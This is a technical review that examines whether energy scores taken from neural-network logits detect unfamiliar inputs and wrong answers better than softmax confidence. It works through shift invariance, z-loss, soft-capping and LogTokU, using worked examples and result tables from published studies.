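Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, had already interpreted a classifier's logits this way and noted that the class probabilities do not determine the energy. Softmax is shift-invariant, so adding any amount c(x), which may differ between inputs, to all the logits for x leaves the probabilities, accuracy and cross-entropy unchanged, but the energy becomes E(x) − c(x). Two classifiers with identical probabilities can therefore rank inputs by energy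 in opposite orders. *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (2025) derives the same result by adding a term that depends only on the input to the energy and recovering the original class probabilities. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) states that the logits define the density only if they contain no such term.

The claim about training is that cross-entropy lowers the energy of familiar inputs. At T = 1, the loss on one example is

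E(x, y) + log Σⱼ exp(−E(x, j))

where y is the right answer. Reducing it lowers the energy of the right answer and raises the energies of the others. Liu and colleagues add that the right answer dominates the sum, so the energy of the whole input falls too.

One small training step shows when this holds. Suppose the step moves each logit directly against the slope of the loss, with step size η. The right answer's logit rises by η(1 − p_y), and every other logit falls by η times its own probability. For small η, the energy score changes by

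−η (p_y − Σⱼ pⱼ²)

In the running example, the sum of the squared probabilities is 0.705. If the right answer is "Paris", the bracket is 0.831 − 0.705 = 0.126 and the energy falls. If it were "London", the bracket would be 0.015 − 0.705 = −0.690 and the energy would rise. If right answers occurred as often as the model's probabilities imply, the average change in energy would be zero.

Real networks share weights between logits, so their training steps are messier, but the result shows that the loss tends to lower the energy of training examples the network already classifies correctly with some confidence. For an image classifier late in training, these are nearly all the training examples, so the claim is roughly true there. But the energy falls because the network predicts labels well, and the loss never includes unfamiliar inputs, whose energy should stay high.

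### What happens when a network learns the density

Grathwohl and colleagues closed the gap by training the density as well. Since log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x), they kept ordinary cross-entropy for the second term and added a procedure for the first:

1. Take an image that the model generated earlier or, 5% of the time, random noise.
2. Change the image in 20 small steps that lower its energy, adding a little noise at each step.
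3. Adjust the weights to lower the energy of a real training image and raise the energy of the generated one.

If the model gives low energy to images that don't resemble the data, the second step tends to find them and the third raises their energy. The common level of the logits now affects the loss, so training constrains it. However, training often diverged and had to be restarted.

The table gives AUROCs for several scores from networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Each AUROC measures how well a score separates these pictures from three other kinds. The first row is for Glow, a generative model trained to give real images a high density. Liu and colleagues supplied the last row.

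| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 pictures | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density from Glow | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Density from Grathwohl and colleagues' network | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Softmax confidence of that same network | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Energy of an ordinary classifier | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

An AUROC of 0.05 means that in about 95% of comparisons, Glow gave a house-number image a higher density than an image of the kind it was trained on. Liu and colleagues cited this problem with generative models as a reason to use a classifier instead, but it also weakens their explanation. If learned densities are bad at detecting unfamiliar images, energy's closeness to a density is a poor reason to expect it to detect them well. Grathwohl and colleagues trained their network so that its energy would behave as a density, but that energy detected unfamiliar images less well than both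 the network's own softmax confidence and the energy of a classifier without such training.

A more likely explanation is that unfamiliar images often fail to produce the features that raise a logit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that detectors based on a classifier's logits or features can only find unconfident predictions and unusual internal representations. Neither is the same as an input coming from another distribution, so some errors will remain however well the detector works.

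Some classes also receive larger logits than others across all familiar data, which affects the energy for reasons unrelated to the particular input. *TriScore* (2026) still starts from the 2020 formula but subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

### The image experiments

The house number with a softmax confidence of 0.99 had an energy of −7.11. The familiar picture beside it, with a confidence of 1.0, had an energy of −11.19. By the identity, their top logits were about 7.1 and 11.2, so the difference in energy was almost entirely a difference in the top logit.

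Liu and colleagues then compared the two scores on six sets of unfamiliar images, using a WideResNet (a common image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN, iSUN and Places365 contain scenes, and SVHN contains house numbers. All figures are percentages, with softmax first and energy second.

| Unfamiliar images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80 / 8.26 | 95.65 / 98.35 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15 / 27.58 | 91.37 / 94.24 |
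| iSUN | 56.03 / 33.68 | 89.83 / 92.62 |
| Places365 | 59.48 / 40.14 | 88.20 / 89.89 |
| SVHN | 48.49 / 35.59 | 91.89 / 90.96 |
| Textures | 59.28 / 52.79 | 88.50 / 85.22 |
| Average | 51.04 / 33.01 | 90.90 / 91.88 |

The energy score became known for cutting average FPR95 by 18 points, but it raised average AUROC by only one point. AUROC fell on textures and on house numbers, the source of the showcase pair. Energy therefore helped a great deal at the one loose threshold that FPR95 measures, but much less across all thresholds. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC by four points but lowered FPR95 only from 80.41% to 73.60%, so the network still accepted almost three quarters of the unfamiliar images.

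### Training the gap with two margins

Since ordinary training leaves the level of the logits free, Liu and colleagues also tried setting it deliberately. They fine-tuned the classifier on familiar images together with a large, varied collection of other images taken from the web. To the usual cross-entropy they added 0.1 times a penalty made of two averages:

- over familiar images, the average of max(0, E(x) − m_in)²
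- over the other images, the average of max(0, m_out − E(x))²

For CIFAR-10, the best margins were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5. The paper's main text swaps the two search ranges, but its appendix gives these values. The loss penalizes a familiar image if its energy is above −23 and an unfamiliar one if its energy is below −5. For the earlier pair, the familiar image would add (−11.19 + 23)² = 139.5 to the loss, and the house number would add (−5 + 7.11)² = 4.5.

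Training with a single margin on the difference between the two energies stabilized the difference, but the energies themselves kept drifting, as expected when the loss constrains only their difference. Using two separate margins made training more stable.

Fine-tuning took about six minutes on one graphics processor and cut the average FPR95 from 33.01% to 3.32%, with an AUROC of 98.92%. Classification error stayed at about 5%. The fair comparison is with Outlier Exposure, an earlier method that uses the same extra images but trains the softmax probabilities on them to be uniform. It reached an FPR95 of 8.53%, so most of the improvement came from training on unfamiliar images, and the energy loss added about five points. The energy loss had a larger advantage on CIFAR-100, where its FPR95 was 47.55%, compared with 58.10% for Outlier Exposure.

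This result depends on the extra images resembling the unfamiliar inputs the model later receives. Wu and colleagues note that suitable collections are scarce in fields such as medical imaging. They instead make the extra examples by transforming the training images, for instance by rotating them.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Detecting wrong answers to familiar questions is a different task from detecting unfamiliar inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which established softmax confidence as the standard baseline, measured the two separately. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives the best possible rule for each. The rule for unfamiliar inputs is to reject those whose density among familiar inputs is low relative to their density among unfamiliar ones, and the rule for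 wrong answers is to reject inputs whose most likely class has a low true probability.

Suppose each input is a single number and there are two equally common classes. The inputs in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −2 for one class and 2 for the other.

| Input | Density | Probability of the likelier class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.9997 |
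| 4 | 0.027 | above 0.9999 |
| 10 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

An input of 10 is unlike anything in either class, yet its class probability is close to 1, so a threshold on softmax confidence would accept it. A threshold on density could reject it. But density is higher at 0 than at 4, although the two classes are equally likely at 0 and the answer at 4 is nearly certain. Even an energy score that tracked density perfectly would therefore flag 4 for checking before 0.

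*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) proves that no score, including energy, can separate right answers from wrong ones better than softmax confidence if the top probability equals the true chance of being right on every input. This condition is far stricter than a low ECE, which a constant score can achieve. Real networks do not meet it exactly, so energy could still work better in practice.

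In tests on image classifiers, the energy score has mostly done worse than softmax confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones on familiar images. The table gives AUROCs for this task, in per cent. The first six rows come from Zhu and colleagues, and the last comes from *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022), which used 200 classes of ImageNet photographs.

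| Dataset and network | Softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 90.13 | 84.72 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.14 | 90.47 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 93.14 | 89.21 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 84.91 | 76.80 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 88.50 | 85.05 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.20 | 78.03 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-50 | 90.41 | 82.05 |

The energy score trails by three to eight points in every row. In a separate comparison, Zhu and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on held-out images also lowered the AUROC for these CIFAR networks, but by less than two points.

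The usual test for detecting unfamiliar images counts every familiar image as one to accept, including those the network misclassifies. Softmax confidence is often low for misclassified images, which lowers its result on this test. Xia and Bouganis found that energy did better with their ResNet-50 and a set of unfamiliar nature photographs because it gave misclassified familiar images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones. It did not move the scores of the unfamiliar images meaningfully further away. When they compared unfamiliar images only with correctly classified ones, the AUROC across all their datasets was 91.00% for softmax and 92.06% for energy.

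The same thing may explain part of the 18-point gain in the 2020 experiments. That network misclassified 5.16% of familiar images, and a threshold low enough to accept 95% of them falls at about the score where the misclassified ones begin.

Larger and newer networks show the same weakness. Heng and Soh measured the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all acceptance rates, so lower is better. Their tests included a text classifier that predicts Amazon review star ratings, and they also evaluated a third score, the gap between the two highest logits.

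| Classifier | Softmax | Energy | Top-two gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, ImageNet photographs | 3.32% | 6.82% | 2.33% |
| CLIP, ImageNet photographs | 9.08% | 14.2% | 4.83% |
| DistilBERT, Amazon reviews | 12.2% | 12.89% | 12.4% |

CLIP matches images to written descriptions. Ranking its answers by energy was worse on average than ranking them at random across seven image sets, most of which included drawings, unusual views or damaged pictures. The gap between the top two logits does not reflect their common level, yet it beat energy in all three rows. The scores perform similarly on the text classifier, with energy slightly behind.

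A deployed system may receive both kinds of bad input, and which score works better then depends on the mixture. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) combined familiar images with each of twelve unfamiliar sets and counted both misclassified and unfamiliar images as errors. Energy gave the lower average error on eight of the sets and softmax confidence on the other four, which included pictures of food and photographs that closely resembled the training classes. Xia and Bouganis avoid choosing between the scores by keeping softmax confidence as the main score and lowering it when a second signal, taken from the network's internal features, is unusually low. On their ResNet-50, this improved detection of most unfamiliar sets and reduced AUROC for finding wrong answers by less than 0.2 points.

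## Whether the overall size of the logits carries information

The main objection to every energy method is that a language model's ordinary training loss doesn't depend on the common level of the logits. The two pairs of logits from Ma and colleagues' *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* show this. If the first token is the right one, they give:

| | 20 and 18 | 30 and 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
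| Cross-entropy | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Energy at T = 1 | −20.13 | −30.13 |

The second input looks far more familiar when judged by energy, but nothing in the loss explains why an input would get one energy rather than the other.

### Why the loss leaves the mean logit alone

In the small training step described earlier, the slope for each logit is its token's probability minus its label, which is 1 for the right token and 0 for the others. For both pairs, the slopes are 0.88 − 1 = −0.12 and 0.12 − 0 = 0.12. The slopes always sum to zero because the probabilities sum to 1 and so do the labels. The step therefore raises the right token's logit by as much as it lowers the others in total, and the mean logit doesn't change.

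The energy can still change during such a step, because it also depends on the gaps between logits. Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, separates the two influences:

log-sum-exp = mean logit + log-sum-exp of the centred logits

Centring means subtracting the mean from every logit. For the four cities, this splits the log-sum-exp of 4.185 into the mean logit, 1.75, and the log-sum-exp of the centred logits, 2.435. The second part depends only on the gaps between logits, which softmax preserves. It equals minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary. The four log-probabilities here are −0.185, −2.185, −3.185 and −4.185, and their average is −2.435.

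The full list of probabilities therefore determines everything in an energy score except the mean logit. The claim that softmax discards useful information depends on whether the mean logit differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, or between right and wrong answers.

### What sets the mean logit in a real network

A network computes all its logits from the same hidden state, the list of numbers it has produced from the text so far. Its last layer stores an output vector for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state. The mean logit is therefore the dot product of the hidden state with the average output vector, as Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) point out in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*.

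This gives defenders of energy scores a possible mechanism. All inputs share the same output vectors, but their hidden states differ, so the mean logit can differ too. If training happened to turn the hidden states of inputs common in training towards the average output vector, the mean logit would indicate familiarity. But the loss doesn't require this. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting the average vector from every output vector leaves the gradient at the hidden state unchanged.

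The output vectors usually start as random values around zero, so their average is close to zero. Plain gradient descent would keep it there, because the updates to the output vectors sum to zero. But developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. If three tokens have slopes of −0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and Adam rescales all three to a size of about 1, the first logit goes up one step and the other two each go down one step, so the mean falls. Over a long training run, such shifts can add up to a large drift.

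Chen and colleagues found that the logits grew more with higher learning rates and longer training. When they replaced Adam in the last layer by gradient descent with momentum, which keeps the updates summing to zero, the logits hardly grew. The choice of optimiser can therefore account for much of the logits' overall level. The drift is in the average output vector, so its effect on an input's energy depends on that input's hidden state. This means it can harm error detection by changing the order of the inputs, which a drift equal for all inputs wouldn't do.

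Weight decay seems a better reason to expect logit size to reflect exposure, but only for the gaps between logits, which can stay large only if the training data keeps pushing the logits apart. Cross-entropy doesn't push the mean logit up, so weight decay mostly opposes the drift in the mean caused by Adam. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) found that logits could become very negative late in training in models without weight decay, and that adding it helped in the larger models tested. Normalisation layers, which rescale the hidden state to a standard size, also limit the logits. Weight decay and normalisation apply to every input, so they can restrain the overall level of the logits without making it higher for familiar questions.

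### Three exposures or three thousand

Ma and colleagues' example of a question that a model has seen three times or 3,000 times, with the same three answers, can be checked by hand. Suppose the vocabulary contains only those three answers and all the logits start at 0. Each answer already has a probability of one third, which is also how often it is right, so the average slope of the loss is zero. After 3,000 repetitions, the logits are still 0 on average, and the energy does not reflect the repetitions.

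The example works better with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, because training raises the logits of the three answers above all the others. Suppose training first raises them to 15 and later to 20, lowering the other logits just enough to keep the mean at zero.

| | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of each answer | 15 | 20 |
| Probability of each answer | 0.330 | 0.333 |
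| Log-sum-exp | 16.1 | 21.1 |
| Log-probability of any other token | −16.1 | −21.1 |

The log-sum-exp clearly reflects the extra training, while the top probability barely changes. That supports Ma and colleagues' intuition about evidence. But the last row, which comes from softmax, contains the same information. An energy score could therefore outperform the top probability by summarising the unlikely tokens better, even if the common level of the logits were noise.

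### The evidence-loss argument

Ma and colleagues argue that training constrains the size of the logits despite shift invariance. Their argument starts from evidential deep learning, a way of training classifiers that treats each output as an amount of evidence and adds a penalty to keep the evidence small unless the data support it. They rewrite cross-entropy as a loss of this kind plus a remainder, which they call a "logits constrainer". If y is the right token, the two parts are:

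- evidence loss = −log[(z_y + 1) / Σⱼ (zⱼ + 1)]
- remainder = −(z_y + 1) + log(z_y + 1) − log Σⱼ (zⱼ + 1) + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + 1)

The algebra is correct. When the parts are added, every term without an exponential cancels except −(z_y + 1), and what is left is ordinary cross-entropy. But this is also the trouble with the argument, as the two pairs of logits show:

| Logits | Evidence loss | Remainder | Total |
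|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 18 | 0.644 | −0.517 | 0.127 |
| 30 and 28 | 0.660 | −0.533 | 0.127 |

The remainder is slightly lower for the larger logits, so on its own it would favor them here. If the second token is the right one, the remainder rises from 1.382 to 1.400 and does act as a penalty, but the evidence loss falls by the same amount. Gradient descent acts on the total, which is the same for both pairs. Any loss can be written as a penalty plus a term that cancels it, so writing the loss this way does not show that training penalizes larger logits. The split is also undefined for logits below −1, where it requires the logarithm of a negative number.

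In the later *Semantic Energy*, Ma and colleagues largely concede the point. They write that logits are "not strictly equivalent to energy" and behave like energies only because of implicit constraints from initialisation and regularisation. They suggest that the training loss itself may have to change. (They describe cross-entropy as invariant to the scale of the logits, but it is invariant only to a shift.)

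Grathwohl and colleagues' density training gave the overall level of the logits a meaning for images. Wang, Che and colleagues (2022) do the same for language models in *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better*. They treat the negative of the next token's logit as an energy and normalise it over all contexts together, so a higher level for one context makes that context more probable than others. To make generated text more coherent, they train the model to lower the energy of real text and raise the energy of text it has generated itself. This meaning depends on the changed loss, so the result is not evidence that the level means the same in a model trained with cross-entropy alone.

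### Z-loss

Some developers add a term to the training loss that depends on the level directly. The usual form of this z-loss is

λ × (log-sum-exp)²

with λ = 0.0001. For logits of 20 and 18 it adds 0.041 to the cross-entropy of 0.127, and for 30 and 28 it adds 0.091. The two pairs no longer have the same loss, and training now favours the smaller one. Kim shows that the slope along a common shift is 2λ times the log-sum-exp, so the z-loss pulls the log-sum-exp towards zero from either side.

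Developers use the z-loss to keep training stable. They usually train language models with 16-bit numbers, and the gaps between the values these can represent widen as the values get larger. Stollenwerk and colleagues repeat an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first token should get a probability of 0.142, but if its logit is rounded to 128, it gets 0.091. Adding the same constant to every logit is therefore certain to leave the probabilities unchanged only if the arithmetic is exact. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained for a very long time at a high learning rate eventually broke down when the last layer used 16-bit arithmetic, but remained stable with 32-bit arithmetic. The z-loss also prevented the breakdown. Rounding can therefore make training fail if the logits get too large, but this gives no reason for familiar inputs to have lower energies.

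The objection to energy scores is that the overall level of the logits is free. The z-loss constrains that level, but with the same target for every input. If training met the target exactly, every log-sum-exp would be zero, every logit would equal its log-probability, and the energy would be the same for all questions. Only deviations from the target could carry information, and they need not follow the usual rule that lower energy means greater familiarity. An unfamiliar input might miss the target in either direction because training had corrected it less. In that case, the distance of the log-sum-exp from zero would be a better score than the energy.

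Z-loss is common in open models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes using it with the standard coefficient in OLMo 2, a model family included in the earlier calibration results. Stollenwerk and colleagues also list Olmo 3 and Meta's Chameleon as models that use z-loss, and mention that Baichuan 2 instead penalises the square of the largest logit. Chen and colleagues report that the latest recipe from Marin, an open project for building language models, includes z-loss, and that removing it made the results substantially worse.

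The OLMo developers also found a small piece of evidence that the overall size of the logits is only loosely tied to performance. Two implementations of the z-loss computed the same penalty but different gradients, probably because of differences in precision. Switching between them didn't change the cross-entropy or the results on downstream tasks. The developers still abandoned the run with the custom version and retrained from the point where the two had diverged.

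### Soft-capping

Another design changes the logits themselves. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) passes each final logit through the function

capped logit = 30 × tanh(logit / 30)

which hardly changes small logits and squeezes large ones so that they stay between −30 and 30. This is logit soft-capping. Applied to the two pairs, it gives:

| Before the cap | After the cap | Probabilities | Energy after the cap |
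|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 18 | 17.48 and 16.11 | 0.80 and 0.20 | −17.71 |
| 30 and 28 | 22.85 and 21.96 | 0.71 and 0.29 | −23.19 |

Adding the same constant to every logit before the cap now changes the predictions, because the cap squeezes the higher pair more. The training loss therefore depends on the level of the uncapped logits. Softmax is still shift-invariant in the capped logits, but the network can no longer shift them freely. The cap also compresses the top of the scale, where energy methods would place the most familiar inputs. The two energies were 10 apart without the cap and are only about 5.5 apart with it. Anyone computing an energy for such a model also needs to say whether they used the capped or uncapped logits, and software that leaves out the cap will get different probabilities as well as different energies.

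Even models in the same family can differ in whether they soft-cap the final logits. The Gemma documentation's *Gemma3 4B* page lists no cap. A copy of the Gemma 4 configuration on Hugging Face sets the cap at 30 again, although the architecture section of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mentions only normalisation layers. The Hugging Face configuration of Essential AI's Rnj-1 has the same cap. With Gemma 4's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, a cap of 30 limits the log-sum-exp to about 42.5. Gemma 3 4B has no such limit, so an energy threshold chosen for one model has no meaning for the other.

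### How much the level varies

Kim measured the mean logit of several older open models on Wikipedia text, and their perplexity before and after centring their output vectors. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The last column gives the 99th percentile of the mean logit's absolute value across tokens.

| Model | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, centred | Size of the mean logit |
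|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.58 | 42.58 | 263.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 29.56 | 29.56 | 273.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 25.43 | 25.43 | 8.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 41.68 | 41.68 | 756.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 24.81 | 24.81 | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 17.42 | 17.42 | 2.7 |

Centring removed the mean logit almost entirely without affecting the predictions. The mean logit also has no sensible relation to how much a model knows. GPT-2 Large predicts text better than GPT-2 Medium, yet its mean logit is about thirty times smaller at this extreme.

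Kim also trained GPT-2 for another 4,800 steps, with and without a version of the z-loss whose target was the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The z-loss cut the log-sum-exp's most extreme deviations from this target from 246.8 to 21.8, while perplexity was 21.07 instead of 21.05. Brief extra training can thus remove most of the level while the model predicts text practically as well as before. An energy detector tuned on the old model could fail on the new one, and an ordinary check of the model's quality would not reveal the problem.

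Stollenwerk and colleagues compared the designs in models they trained themselves, with up to 221 million parameters. Without any safeguard, the mean logit diverged at high learning rates. Z-loss and soft-capping prevented this, but the mean logit settled at negative values. This is expected for z-loss, because if the log-sum-exp is zero, the mean logit equals the average log-probability, which is at most −10.8 for their vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Their own method, μ-centering, subtracts the average output vector after every training step, which keeps the mean logit at zero for every input.

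These experiments show that the level depends heavily on how a model was trained. They do not compare familiar questions with unfamiliar ones, or right answers with wrong ones, so differences in level within a single model may still be informative. The nearest evidence comes from *Semantic Energy*, where token energy had an AUROC of 59% to 67% on questions for which every sampled answer meant the same thing. But token energy is minus the sum of the token's log-probability and the log-sum-exp, so it combines softmax confidence with the level, and the result cannot show which of the two helped.

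To test whether the overall size of the logits carries information, a researcher could compute an energy score for a set of answers, subtract the mean logit from every logit, and compute the score again. The subtraction doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so any fall in AUROC would measure how much the mean logit had contributed. If the AUROC stayed the same or rose, the useful part of the score could have been computed from the softmax probabilities alone.

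### Who can compute an energy

Measuring the overall size of the logits requires the raw values, which in practice usually means running an open-weight model. An interface that returns log-probabilities has already subtracted the log-sum-exp from every logit. The exponentials of a complete set of log-probabilities sum to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the energy computed from them at T = 1 is zero for every input. Logits of 20 and 18 become log-probabilities of −0.127 and −2.127, and so do logits of 30 and 28.

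An energy score computed from a shortened list of log-probabilities is another form of softmax confidence. Suppose an interface returns only the two most likely tokens, Paris and Lyon, with log-probabilities of −0.185 and −2.185. Their log-sum-exp is −0.058, which gives an "energy" of 0.058. This is minus the logarithm of the two tokens' combined probability of 0.943. It varies from question to question, so it looks like a real energy score, but it carries no information about the overall size of the logits.

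A user who had the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary could still compute the energy of the centred logits, which depends only on the gaps between logits, but could not recover the mean logit. How much is lost depends on the model. If a z-loss has brought the log-sum-exp close to zero everywhere, the log-probabilities are nearly the same as the logits, and the provider is withholding very little. For a model like the original GPT-2, whose mean logit could exceed 260 in magnitude, the energy and the log-probabilities are almost unrelated.

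## Scores that treat logits as evidence, and semantic energy

Two methods from 2025, LogTokU and Semantic Energy, rely on the overall size of a language model's raw logits to find wrong answers. Both come from teams led by Huan Ma of Tianjin University. Papers in this area use "energy" for more than one quantity.

### Several quantities called energy

At one position in a text, the energy score at T = 1 is minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits. Averaging it over the positions of an answer gives one number for the whole answer. Token energy is minus the logit of the single token that the model produced, and it too can be averaged over the answer. A token's log-probability is its logit minus the log-sum-exp, so

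token energy = −log p(token) − log-sum-exp

For the question about the capital of France, this gives:

| Token produced | −log p | Token energy | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.185 | −4 | −4.185 |
| London | 4.185 | 0 | −4.185 |

The energy score is the same whichever city the model names. Paris scores better than London by exactly 4 on both token energy and log-probability, because both tokens share the same log-sum-exp.

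Token energy and log-probability can therefore rank answers differently only across positions or questions where the log-sum-exp differs. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.5 where the log-sum-exp is 20, and another has a probability of 0.9 where it is 18. Their token energies are −19.31 and −17.89, so the first answer ranks higher by token energy and the second by log-probability. Token energy can beat log-probability at finding errors only if its ranking is right more often than wrong when the two differ.

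*Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* builds yet another score, from the differences between energies at successive tokens.

### How LogTokU turns logits into two uncertainties

LogTokU, short for logits-induced token uncertainty, is the method that Ma and colleagues propose in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*. It borrows from evidential deep learning and treats logits as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. Large parameters concentrate it tightly around one list, and small ones spread it widely. At each position, the method works as follows:

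1. Take the K largest logits, α₁ to α_K, and discard the rest as noise.
2. Add them up to get the total evidence, α₀.
3. Compute the aleatoric uncertainty (AU), which is meant to be high when several tokens compete.
4. Compute the epistemic uncertainty (EU), which is meant to be high when the model lacks knowledge.

The formulas are

AU = −Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) × [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

EU = K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1)

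where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. The second formula is simpler than it looks. It equals 1 divided by one plus the mean of the K largest logits, so ranking tokens by EU is the same as ranking them by that mean.

Each of the two uncertainties can be high or low, which gives four cases. The table illustrates them with K = 2 and made-up logits. The probabilities come from a softmax over the two tokens.

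| Logits | Top probability | AU | EU | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.583 | 0.333 | The model lacks knowledge |
| 4 and 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.333 | It lacks knowledge but has one suggestion |
| 20 and 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.091 | It is sure of one token |
| 10 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.669 | 0.091 | It knows several good tokens |

Softmax confidence is 0.50 in both the top and the bottom row, although the two rows have opposite interpretations under this method. The president example, whose top probability was 0.377, belongs in the bottom row because the model had learned about many presidents. Ma and colleagues contrast this with a question about the future of the universe, for which the model had learned a single hypothesis and gave it a very high probability. They place that answer in the second row. In a medical dialogue, a recommendation of chromium for diabetes fell in the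 top row, and a comma that many other words could have replaced fell in the bottom row.

The formulas separate the cases less cleanly with realistic logits. AU uses each logit's share of the total, without the exponentials of softmax. For logits of 20 and 10, softmax gives the top token a probability of 0.99995, but the shares are two thirds and one third, and the AU is 0.620. Two tokens tied at a logit of 2 have a lower AU, 0.583. Adding the same amount to both logits also changes AU, so AU partly measures the overall logit level, which EU is supposed to capture.

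Ma and colleagues offer a proof that training raises the total evidence, measured as the sum of the K largest logits. If the correct token is among those K, a small training step raises the sum by the step size times the probability outside the K tokens. Otherwise, the sum falls. When the K tokens already hold 99.9% of the probability, further repetition adds almost nothing, so the proof gives little support to the idea that evidence keeps growing with every exposure.

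The formulas also assume positive logits. If a z-loss brought the log-sum-exp to exactly zero, every logit would be zero or negative and the Dirichlet distribution would be undefined. Replacing negative logits with zero would then set EU to 1 at every position.

### Choosing when to give a second answer

The first test of LogTokU examined whether a model can use EU to decide when to offer more than one answer. The task, from the SemEval benchmark, was to label tweets with emotions such as anger or joy, and several labels could be right for the same tweet. The model always gave its most likely label and added a second if EU was low. The second label earned a point if it was correct and lost one if it was wrong.

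LogTokU had the highest score on all six Llama models. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 1.6 points on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 11.4 points on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where it scored 86.2%. But the probability baseline added a second label when the top probability was high, which is odd because a top probability of 0.95 leaves at most 0.05 for the second label. The experiment didn't include a more natural rule based on the second label's own probability.

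### Finding wrong answers with LogTokU

To score a whole answer, Ma and colleagues define a token's reliability as 1/(AU × EU) and average it over the least reliable tokens. They tested this on TruthfulQA with two kinds of label. One used the BLEURT cut-off of 0.5, and the other came from a Llama 3 model that compared the answer with the references. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

| Model | Token entropy, BLEURT | LogTokU, BLEURT | Token entropy, judge | LogTokU, judge |
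|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.3 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 59.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 72.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 | 61.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.1 | 71.8 | 56.3 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 3B | 68.6 | 71.0 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.5 | 73.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.0 | 69.7 | 55.3 | 61.0 |

LogTokU beat token entropy, which comes from softmax probabilities, in every row. Its lead averaged 5.5 points with the similarity labels but 2.8 with the judge, where none of its AUROCs reached 67%.

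The lead also depends on how many tokens the average includes. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with BLEURT labels, LogTokU scored 79.8% when it used the 25 least reliable tokens. With all the tokens, it scored 69.1%, and token entropy scored 68.8%. Using only the 25 least reliable tokens tends to lower the reliability scores of long answers. If BLEURT also marks long answers as wrong more often, some of the lead may come from answer length.

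Later tests gave mixed results. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared LogTokU with token probability and token entropy, using Llama 2 70B and Qwen3 32B on three question sets. LogTokU scored 4 to 9 points higher than the better alternative in three of the six comparisons and within a point of it in the other three. Huan Ma also took part in this study.

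A separate team found worse results in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2025), which compared LogTokU with the mean log-probability of the answer. Each cell gives the AUROC for mean log-probability first and LogTokU second.

| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 9B | 0.597 / 0.541 | 0.774 / 0.683 | 0.757 / 0.666 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.591 / 0.642 | 0.774 / 0.773 | 0.635 / 0.565 |
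| Gemma 3 12B | 0.545 / 0.489 | 0.806 / 0.611 | 0.683 / 0.791 |

LogTokU won two of the nine comparisons. Its average was 0.640, compared with 0.685 for a score that uses only ordinary log-probabilities. The two wins were sizeable, so the logits may contain useful information for some models and tasks, but it would be hard to know in advance which ones.

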